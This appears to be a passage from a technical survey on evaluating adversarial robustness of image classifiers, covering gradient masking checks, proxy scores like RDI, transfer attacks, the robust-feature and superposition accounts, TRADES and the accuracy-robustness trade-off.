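A proxy has to agree with a credible measurement of robust accuracy, so the tester should first measure every model with a strong attack that has passed the usual checks. Comparing the proxy with those measurements then has four parts.

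1. **Compare models within one training family.** Suppose five models are undefended and five adversarially trained. A score that separates the two groups perfectly but ranks at random inside them still gets about 35 of 45 pairs right, a Kendall correlation of 0.56. It would be useless for choosing among the five robust models.
2. **Include models that mask their gradients.** These are the cases where a cheap test is most likely to mislead. Good candidates are a model after catastrophic overfitting and an unstable TRADES run.
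3. **Test on a family that played no part in choosing the score.** The tester should fix the formula, the layer and any thresholds before looking at the new models.
4. **Multiply the logits by 0.1 and by 10.** No prediction changes, so the score should not change either.

The proxy should also beat the alternatives that need no new method, namely clean accuracy and an attack on a few hundred images.

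### The checks applied to RDI

Song and colleagues' version of RDI has the best ranking results of the scores that avoid attacks. Among ordinarily trained models, its ranking matched the attack results perfectly. That is very unlikely to be luck, but the attacks were not strong. On CIFAR-10, their PGD took ten steps of 0.0025 under a budget of 0.1, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.025 from its starting point. The undefended networks kept between 9% and 25% accuracy on average over the four attacks. A stronger attack at that budget would probably have left almost no differences in accuracy to rank.

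Clean accuracy ranks networks nearly as well as RDI on the harder datasets. It puts the six CIFAR-100 networks in the same order as RDI, and it orders 20 of 21 pairs correctly on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It ranks the six CIFAR-10 networks poorly, so RDI adds information there. For adversarially trained models, the best evidence is *Auto-ART*'s ranking of ten models, which uses the other formula.

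Song and colleagues did not test any models known to mask their gradients. *Auto-ART* tested 12 such set-ups, and its RDI alone flagged five of them (42%). Combining RDI with two other signals raised this to 92%. The 92% in the ablation table is therefore a share of known masking cases, although the abstract describes it as a share of flagged ones. One of the added signals, which *Auto-ART* calls FOSC, is just the average length of the loss gradient, so a model with zero gradients would pass it. Catastrophic overfitting would be a demanding test for RDI, which uses only clean images. Clean accuracy rises during the collapse, so RDI might rise too.

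The evidence is mixed for a new training family. Song and colleagues found that almost all adversarially trained networks had a higher RDI than the same design trained normally, but a tester usually also has to compare different designs. If the class centres are equally spaced, the undefended CIFAR-10 networks in the table above would score between 0.59 and 0.65 on *Auto-ART*'s index. RobustBench models with scores in that range have robust accuracies of 63% to 66%, while one with 43% scores 0.34. The conversion is rough because the two papers may take features from different layers, but it suggests that a score of 0.6 doesn't distinguish a robust model from an undefended one.

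RDI passes the rescaling check. If the features come from the layer before the logits, rescaling the logits doesn't affect them. If the features are the logits themselves, $B$ and $W$ are multiplied by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

A function that saturates does change the score. For example, one class could have inputs at 0.5 and 1.5 and the other at −0.5 and −1.5, with $\tanh(kx)$ from the smoothness example as the only feature. The input margins are the same for every $k$, but RDI rises from 0.68 at $k = 1$ to 1.00 at $k = 50$, where every feature is almost exactly 1 or −1. RDI measures distances between features without measuring how far an input must move to change its features.

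This matters most if RDI is built into training, which Song and colleagues propose as a replacement for adversarial training that needs less computation. Training could then raise a network's score by saturating its features, without moving the decision boundary.

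## Finding out by experiment which mechanism is at work

A larger input margin only restates a classifier's robustness as a distance. Explaining the robustness means finding out why that distance is large. The logit margin may be larger, the scores may change less for a given change in the input, or the model may rely on patterns in the image that small changes can't erase. Before looking for any of these, a tester needs to rule out that the attack simply missed adversarial inputs that exist.

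### What each mechanism predicts

A tester can vary an attack in four ways and check whether the measured robust accuracy changes. The table gives the expected results for a decision boundary that really is far from the inputs and for three kinds of gradient masking.

| Change to the attack | Distant boundary | Gradients rounded to zero | Random gradients | Gradients that mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
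| Use the score difference as the loss | Small drop | Large drop | Small drop | Uncertain |
| Average the gradient over random choices | No change | No change | Large drop | No change |
| Add black-box and transferred attacks | Small drop | Large drop | Large drop from transferred attacks, perhaps not from Square | Large drop |
| Enlarge the budget | Steady fall to zero | Levels off above zero | Often a normal fall | Levels off or falls slowly |

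These are tendencies, and real models can have several faults at once. For example, Popovic and colleagues' noisy networks passed the budget check and failed only when the attack averaged the gradient.

An experimenter can remove randomness by averaging the gradient or by switching off the model's noise. Averaging the gradient leaves the classifier unchanged, so any drop in accuracy comes from a better attack. Switching off the noise produces a different classifier, which may be more or less robust than the original.

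The first column covers both a larger logit margin and a slower response. All four changes act on the attack, and an attack's success within a budget depends only on where the boundary lies, so distinguishing these two explanations requires measuring the model itself.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a new defence raises accuracy under PGD from 45% to 60% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The baseline is an adversarially trained network, and the defence adds a new training loss and random noise inside the network. Both networks have a clean accuracy of 84%. The numbers in this example are invented.

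The assessor runs every attack on both networks, because part of the baseline's 45% may also come from failed attacks. An image counts as robust only if it survives all the attacks run so far.

| Attacks so far | Baseline | Defence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Also PGD on the score difference | 44% | 55% | 11 points |
| Also PGD with averaged gradients | 44% | 51% | 7 points |
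| Also Square and transferred attacks | 43% | 49% | 6 points |

Nine of the fifteen points came from weaknesses in the original attack. The rows don't show exactly how much each weakness contributed, because an image that two attacks can break counts only toward the one that ran first. Enlarging the budget reveals no further problem, since the accuracy of both networks falls to 0% by 64/255. The attack also passes the binarization test on both networks.

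The defence still has a robust accuracy of 49% with the noise switched off. The noise therefore added nothing to that figure, and the assessor leaves it off to simplify the remaining measurements.

The next step is to split the gain in distance. For each image, let $D$ be the distance that FAB finds and $\gamma/L$ the distance that the logit margin and local Lipschitz constant guarantee. Writing $k$ for the ratio of the first to the second gives

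$$\ln D = \ln\gamma - \ln L + \ln k .$$

The assessor averages the logarithms over the images that both networks classify correctly, which is the same as using geometric means. Multiplying a network's scores by a constant changes both $\gamma$ and $L$, so the assessor first divides each network's scores by their standard deviation over the test set.

| Geometric mean | Baseline | Defence | Contribution to the change in $\ln D$ |
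|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin $\gamma$ | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.29 |
| Local Lipschitz constant $L$ | 100 | 62.5 | +0.47 |
| Looseness of the bound $k$ | 1.60 | 1.47 | −0.09 |
| FAB distance $D$ | 0.0320 | 0.0352 | +0.10 in total |

The defence increased the distance by 10%. The increase came from a smaller slope, meaning that the logits respond more slowly to changes in the input, but a smaller logit margin cancelled more than half of the slope's effect. The change in looseness is nearly as large as the total change in distance, so these effect sizes are rough, but it is far too small to reverse the finding about the slope.

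This split fails when $k$ changes as much as $L$ does. A training method might flatten one steep spot that no short path to the boundary crosses. $L$ would then fall sharply while $D$ stayed the same, and it would be wrong to credit smoothness. In the earlier tanh example, the bound based on the steepest slope anywhere nearby differed by a factor of 38 between two functions whose boundaries were equally distant. Estimating $L$ by search adds further error if the estimates are too low by different amounts for the two networks.

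Replacing $L$ with the average slope along the line to the nearest boundary point would avoid the looseness, but that slope is $\gamma$ divided by $D$, so the split would always balance and could never be used to find a mistake.

The split also depends on how the scores are scaled. Doubling the defence's scores would give it a logit margin of 3.0 and an $L$ of 125. The logit margin would then seem to explain the whole gain, although the classifier's decisions would be the same. The assessor should therefore repeat the split with another reasonable scale. If the two splits point to different explanations, the assessor can safely conclude only that the ratio of logit margin to slope improved.

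### Which parts of margin training matter

The split shows how two trained networks differ, but not which part of the training caused the difference. To find the cause, researchers add or remove one component at a time, which is called ablation. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) applies ablation to two methods that train a network to have larger input margins.

The simpler method, by Elsayed and colleagues, applies FAB's linear formula once, dividing the score gap by the size of its gradient. Training treats the gradient's size as a constant to save computation. Xu and colleagues' more complex method, DyART, finds the boundary with FAB and computes how the distance to it changes with the model's weights. It also starts with ordinary training and uses an exponential loss that penalizes the smallest margins most.

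Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and added DyART's components to the simpler method. For each set of runs, the table shows the model that did best under APGD-CE at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
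| With exponential loss as well | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Simple loss with FAB distances | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| With FAB and a smoothed boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

The initial training period and the exponential loss raised accuracy under APGD-CE, but AutoAttack, a better set of attacks, reduced it to almost zero. The two components therefore only made one attack fail more often, which contradicts Brooks and colleagues' conclusion that they greatly improve robustness. Ranking models by accuracy under APGD-CE would put the one with 0.1% robust accuracy well above DyART.

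The simple loss may produce this masking because its denominator is constant. Training can then lower the loss by widening the gap between scores, but not by reducing the slope. If the network widens the gap by scaling up its scores, the cross-entropy gradient may round to zero, as it did for the ballot classifiers. Brooks and colleagues don't report the size of the scores, so this is a guess. Rerunning APGD with the score difference as its loss would test it.

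Their other main conclusion, that computing the margin's gradient accurately matters most, has better support, since DyART was the only method with substantial accuracy under AutoAttack. But it isn't clear whether the FAB variants included the initial training and exponential loss, so DyART may differ from them in more than how it computes the gradient. An accurate gradient also isn't sufficient, because the DyART model with the highest clean accuracy, 84.9%, had 18.8% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack.

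### Reinforcement learning and unstable gradients

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao et al., 2026) reports a large gain from changing how a network learns. In ordinary training, the loss compares the network's output with the correct label. In the paper's method, the network samples a label from its own predicted probabilities and receives a reward if the label is correct. Half the time, it instead picks a label uniformly at random to encourage exploration.

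On CIFAR-10, this raised a six-layer network's accuracy under PGD from 5.0% to 55.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.5%. The attack's $\ell_2$ budget was 7.0, fourteen times the usual 0.5 and enough to change every pixel value by about 32/255.

Zou and colleagues measured gradients to explain the gain. During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and −0.2 for the reward-trained one. The gradient's length was about 0.6 for the ordinary network and 0.1 for the reward-trained one. The reward-trained network's gradient also changed direction more when they added small random noise to the image. They conclude that PGD follows unreliable directions and makes little progress at each step.

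These measurements describe gradient masking, so they don't rule it out. Li and colleagues used low agreement between an attack's successive gradients as a warning sign of gradient masking. A negative cosine means that each step partly reverses the last, which smaller steps might avoid. The shorter gradients don't necessarily slow the attack, because PGD in the $\ell_2$ norm rescales each nonzero gradient to length one before taking a step.

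Zou and colleagues also prove two bounds, one on how much the loss can rise along PGD's path and one on how far the logit margin can fall at the point PGD reaches. Both apply only to that path, so a different search could find an input that the model misclassifies even if PGD finds none.

Transferred attacks show that the apparent robustness from plain reward training was largely attack failure. Attacking the reward-trained network directly left it with 48.8% accuracy. In the same experiment, adversarial examples built on the ordinary network, with the same norm and budget, left it with 8.3%, so attack failure accounted for at least 40 points of its apparent robustness. The budget test also indicates attack failure, since raising the budget from 0.5 to 7.0 lowered accuracy only from 71.2% to 55.8%.

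Under AutoAttack, the two networks scored almost the same, at 11.6% and 12.0%. This is weaker evidence than the transfer result because the paper gives a budget of 7.0 without clearly stating the norm, and the percentages resemble its $\ell_\infty$ PGD results at 8/255.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples still exist for the reward-trained network, but they call gradient disruption a robustness mechanism and say it forces attackers to use more sophisticated methods. However, the transferred attack needed only an ordinary network of the same design trained on the same data.

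The baseline results also look doubtful. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy at a budget of 7.0, and a pretrained one kept 67.6%. A failed attack is the more likely explanation, because PGD normally reduces the accuracy of undefended networks to almost zero at much smaller budgets. Zou and colleagues instead attribute the results to the smoother representations of deeper networks.

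Combining reward training with adversarial training gave a more durable result. On CIFAR-10, this network had 32.4% accuracy after all the AutoAttack attacks, compared with 19.6% for ordinary adversarial training. Against examples transferred from the undefended network, it had 30.9% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for ordinary adversarial training. Disrupted gradients can't easily explain a gain that survives transferred attacks, so the boundary probably did move away from the data.

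The reward may not have caused the combined method's advantage. The reward-trained networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the others for 100, so the combined method trained on twenty times as many attacked images. A fair control would be ordinary adversarial training for 2,000 epochs. The advantage was also smaller on harder data, at 15.1% against 14.0% on CIFAR-100 and 8.9% against 8.1% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

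### Weak points that robust models share

Transferred attacks can also show whether robust models rely on the same parts of an image. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared four undefended and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers of different designs. For each image, they recorded the gradient's sign at every pixel value where its magnitude exceeded a small threshold, and zero elsewhere. The maps were similar for pairs of robust models, but nearly unrelated for any pair that included an undefended model.

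At a budget of 4/255, adversarial examples built on one robust classifier fooled another on 5.8% of images on average. Direct attacks on the same classifiers succeeded on 14% to 42%. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", seems too strong for such a low transfer rate. The gap also matches the table's prediction for when the gradients work, although a weak transferred attack can't prove that they do.

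A tester who uses transferred attacks should choose the stand-in model carefully. Examples built on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images, while a direct attack succeeded on 32.2%, so that stand-in could not have exposed a masked model. The best choice is usually a model trained in a similar way to the target, though an undefended one was enough against Zou and colleagues' reward-trained network.

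The effect was much larger for purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. PGD examples built without accounting for the purifier fooled DiffPure, one such defense, on 6.0% of images. Examples built by attacking through DDIM, a simpler diffusion purifier, fooled DiffPure on 63.6%, and the average over eight purifiers and the unprotected classifier was 80.4%. Most of DiffPure's apparent resistance therefore came from testing it with an attack that didn't account for purification.

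Wang and colleagues attribute this transfer to weak points that the purifiers share, but the shared weakness may instead be in the classifier. Every system they tested ended in the same undefended ResNet-50, and the examples built through DDIM fooled that classifier on 87.6% of images with no purifier at all. Wang and colleagues argue that a shared classifier isn't enough to explain the transfer, because examples built through a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. That result shows that a change has to survive purification, but it doesn't show that the purifiers add a weakness of their own. Repeating the experiment with a different classifier behind each purifier would separate the two explanations.

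### Patterns that predict the class but are easy to reverse

Similar sensitivity maps suggest that robust models use similar features of an image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that features also explain why ordinary models are vulnerable. It drew on the distinction between robust and non-robust features in *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

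For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is a useful, non-robust feature.

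Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values has a mean of 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single value is weak evidence of the class, but the noise in the average of all the values has a standard deviation of only 0.0018, so the average identifies the class almost perfectly. An attacker who can change each value by 0.031 can move the average from 0.01 to −0.021 and reverse the answer. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize the use of this feature.

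Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by removing non-robust features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the training image. The adjusted image should then contain mainly features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good clean accuracy and some robustness. When they built the images with an undefended network, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

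Their best-known experiment keeps the non-robust features and makes the others useless:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Change the image slightly so that an undefended network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the changed image "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a new network on this set only, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

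With target classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version, every class had a fixed target, so that dogs, for example, were always labeled as the next class. A network that relied on visible features would then mislabel a real dog, yet the network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of test images correctly. The small adversarial changes must therefore have contained information that also applies to real images of the target classes.

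### Objections and later tests

The adversarial changes could also contain faint traces of robust features, such as a slightly more catlike outline. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of accuracy in the version with random targets. Their share of the total accuracy is uncertain, because Goh gives the total as 88%, while the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. With fixed targets, the estimate was only 6.8 points out of 44. The objection therefore weakens the random-target version much more than the fixed-target one.

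*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other adversarial examples contain no such information. Its attack searches for changes that fool one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still give the correct answer. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The second column of the table gives the share of attacks that also fooled a freshly trained network. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images, measured first against the correct labels and then against the shifted ones.

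| Attack | Fools a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the original network almost every time, but they rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the real classes. Such examples seem to be quirks of a single network.

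Ilyas and colleagues replied that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and their original paper does concede other causes. They added, convincingly, that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and learnable features, since the examples lost both together. They also said that networks trained with fixed targets learn the non-robust features better than the visible ones. This fits the $\ell_2$ results in the table but not the $\ell_\infty$ ones, where PGD-trained networks followed the shifted labels more often.

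A second experiment by Nakkiran produced vulnerability without any non-robust feature in the data. The images were entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 to each value. A ResNet-18 trained to fit 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network. Nakkiran suggests that fitting the wrong labels forced the network to have a high Lipschitz constant.

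Later work has tried to locate the fragile features inside networks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) extends the account by Ilyas and colleagues and argues that networks entangle robust and non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a more specific cause. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature, an attacker who raises each by 0.2 raises the target by 1.0.

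Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When they made features rarer in the data, the networks used more superposition and, apart from one dip, became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and average interference in the robust networks was about half that in the others. This is causal evidence in both directions, but only for toy networks. Gorton and Lewis also measured the attack's success by reconstruction error instead of wrong labels.

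In a real ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could change only the robustness. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's internal activity from a few active features at a time, and found that the activity of more robust networks was easier to reconstruct. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But adversarial training may make internal activity simpler in ways that don't depend on superposition, so the result is suggestive at most.

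### How features relate to margin and smoothness

The feature account gives one reason why the ratio of logit margin to slope is small, so it is compatible with explanations based on those two quantities. In the example with 3,072 slightly shifted values, a classifier that uses only their average has an input margin of about 0.01. No training penalty can increase that margin unless the classifier uses a feature on which the classes differ by more, such as a large difference in brightness.

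Features limit how robust a classifier can be, but a classifier with good features may still fall short of that limit. Nakkiran's black and white images had a perfectly robust feature, yet the network still learned a steep function around it. Features are also only one possible explanation for a small ratio. Others include fitted label errors and interference between features.

Testing whether adversarial examples transfer between models helps to tell these causes apart. If models share fragile features because the features are in the data, the examples should transfer between separately trained models, and a new model should be able to learn from them. Neither result is expected if the examples exploit quirks of one network. Examples built on an ordinary network easily fooled Zou and colleagues' reward-trained network, so it probably still used the ordinary network's features. Superposition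 is harder to distinguish from the feature account. Gorton and Lewis think adversarial changes encode overlapping combinations of useful features, so they also predict that a new network can learn from relabelled images.

### Gradients that look like objects

Researchers often present images of a model's gradient as evidence of robustness. An undefended network's gradient usually looks like noise, while an adversarially trained network's may trace the outline of the object. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the robust classifiers' gradients were concentrated on the meaningful regions of the image and close to zero elsewhere.

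A recognisable gradient is evidence about which features a model uses near that image. It also makes some kinds of masking less likely, because a gradient that has rounded to zero or is pure noise can't show the outline of an object. Both the feature account and superposition predict clearer gradients in robust models, so recognisable gradients don't help to choose between them.

Pictures of gradients don't show how far an image is from the decision boundary. A linear classifier whose weights outline a cat has the same gradient for every image, including those right next to its decision boundary. Software that displays a gradient also usually rescales it to fill the range of colours, which hides the gradient's size. Ensemble Everything Everywhere produces recognisable cats but has little robustness, so such pictures are not reliable evidence of robustness.

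## How accuracy trades off against stability

Training a classifier to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly, while an adversarially trained one classified 83.5% correctly. Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable or whether better training, more data or larger networks could remove it.

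### Two ways to be wrong under attack

An attacked image can count as an error because the classifier already got it wrong, or because the classifier got it right but a permitted change reverses the answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as an exact identity:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

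A classifier's robust error is the sum of its clean error and its boundary error. Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that it gets wrong, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary. For example, one CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 84.9% on clean inputs and 56.6% under 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Its robust error was 43.4%, made up of 15.1 points of clean error and 28.3 points of boundary error. The true boundary error may be larger, because PGD can miss adversarial examples.

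Clean error and robust error can conflict. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no clean errors, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe's edge, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always returns the same class is wrong on half the inputs. Because it has no boundary, its robust error is also 50%, and it would rank first by robust accuracy.

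### How TRADES weights the two errors

TRADES gives each error its own term in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term compares the output with the correct label $y$, so minimizing it reduces clean error. The second compares the output for the image with the output for its attacked copy, so minimizing it pushes the boundary away from the image, whether or not the classifier labels the image correctly. Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ where later papers write $\beta$. In the stripes example, a very small $\beta$ leads to the striped classifier and a very large $\beta$ to the constant one.

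When a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a single score, the second term is an upper bound on the boundary error. If a permitted change crosses the boundary, the scores before and after have opposite signs, so their product is negative. The loss functions that Zhang and colleagues use are at least 1 for negative products, so the average penalty can't be smaller than the share of inputs near the boundary. They tested the full inequality on a network that distinguishes handwritten ones from threes, and the two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007. The ten-class version, which uses cross-entropy, is a heuristic extension of this proof.

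Ordinary adversarial training compares the classifier's prediction on the attacked image with the correct label. This single term covers both errors, so the designer can't weight them separately. The second TRADES term also needs no label, so the designer can apply it to unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested each model with 20 steps of PGD at a maximum perturbation of 0.031. The boundary error in the table is the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack.

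| β | Clean accuracy | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 64.8% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 46.4% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 34.2% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 31.1% | 50.6% |

As β rises along this curve, each additional point of robust accuracy requires a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. The boundary error falls by three points in that last step, but an increase in clean error offsets about two of them. TRADES sometimes masks gradients at low β, so the robust accuracies in the upper rows may be too high.

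The trade-off is much smaller on an easier task. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

### An example in which the conflict is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument that no training method can remove the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues construct data with one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the label could be $y = \pm 1$, with a strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and 10,000 weak features that each have a mean of $0.03y$ and a variance of 1.

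A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 gives the right label 99.9% of the time, because the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and its mean is three standard deviations from zero. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because that feature is always 1 or −1 and a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

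No way of combining the two kinds of feature avoids this tradeoff. Suppose the attacker takes a positive input whose strong feature is correct and shifts its weak features, so that the strong feature is 1 and the weak features have a mean of −0.03. A clean negative input whose strong feature is wrong looks the same, so a classifier that labels one correctly must mislabel the other. These attacked inputs make up 95% of the positive class, while the clean inputs they match make up 5% of the negative class. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% has at most 1.9%.

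Accuracy and stability conflict in this example only if the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the budget is at least twice the weak features' mean. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could rely on it alone and lose no accuracy. At a budget of 0.01, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature. Whether images resemble this example therefore depends on their features and the size of the budget.

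### Classes that lie far apart

Yang and colleagues looked for evidence of such a conflict in real images by measuring the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
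| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

An attacker could turn two images of different classes into the same image only if they were within twice the budget of each other. All the measured distances between classes are larger than that. In CIFAR-10, the smallest is almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. Yang and colleagues removed a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet before measuring.

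They then proved that separated classes allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, \text{class } i\big),$$

where the distance is to the closest possible member of the class, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest value. An input's own class has a value of 0, and every other class has a value of at least 2. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so the order can't reverse. This is the guaranteed distance $\gamma/(2L)$ with a gap of 2 and a slope of $1/r$. If CIFAR-10's classes really are 0.212 apart, such a classifier would make no errors at any budget below 0.106, more than three times the usual one.

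Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They point out that the data in Tsipras and colleagues' example are not separated, because the weak features can take any value and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. They also consider the example's budget unrealistically large compared with the distance between classes.

However, a finite sample from that example would easily pass Yang and colleagues' separation test. Two independent inputs differ at random in 10,000 features, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest of those differences. Among 50,000 such inputs, even the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The conflict between accuracy and stability is provable in this example, but the measured distances don't reveal it. Large distances between the images in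 a dataset therefore can't show that the underlying classes are separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers the whole distribution only if the available images represent it well.

Their measurement rules out the simplest explanation for the errors on these test sets, that images of different classes are too close for any classifier to separate. People also recognize most of these photographs and don't notice changes of 8/255, which is further evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust to changes of that size.

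### From existence to learning

The classifier in the proof requires the distance to every image that could belong to a class, but a training algorithm has only a sample of those images. If it measures distances to the training images instead, a new dog image might be 0.25 from the nearest cat and 0.30 from the nearest dog. The classifier would then label the dog a cat, even though the classes are still separated. The theorem also applies to arbitrary labels if the inputs are far enough apart, but nobody could learn to predict random labels for new images.

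Accuracy on training and test images shows where current methods fall short. The table uses results from Yang and colleagues, who measured robust accuracy with a ten-step PGD attack.

| Dataset and training method | Clean, training | Clean, test | Robust, training | Robust, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
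| CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 96.2% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 82.3% |

The adversarially trained network is both accurate and robust on its CIFAR-10 training images, so it has enough capacity to be both on that set. Most of its robustness doesn't carry over to new images. From training to test images, its clean accuracy falls by 16 points and its robust accuracy by 50, while the ordinary network's clean accuracy falls by 6.

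This pattern suggests that a shortage of data is part of the problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites several proofs that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even for simple kinds of data. It also describes robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training lowers the robust loss on training images but reduces robustness on test images.

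Better use of the same data can raise both clean and robust accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adding dropout to TRADES improved both. With β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% on SVHN and by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. The networks without dropout had therefore not reached a limit where raising one accuracy requires lowering the other.

### The law of robustness

The size of the network may also limit robustness. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model with few parameters can't fit noisy data closely and also respond slowly to its input. For $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each and a model with $p$ parameters, their law states that, apart from constants,

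$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. A model needs about $n$ parameters to fit the data at all, but about $nd$ to fit it with a small $L$.

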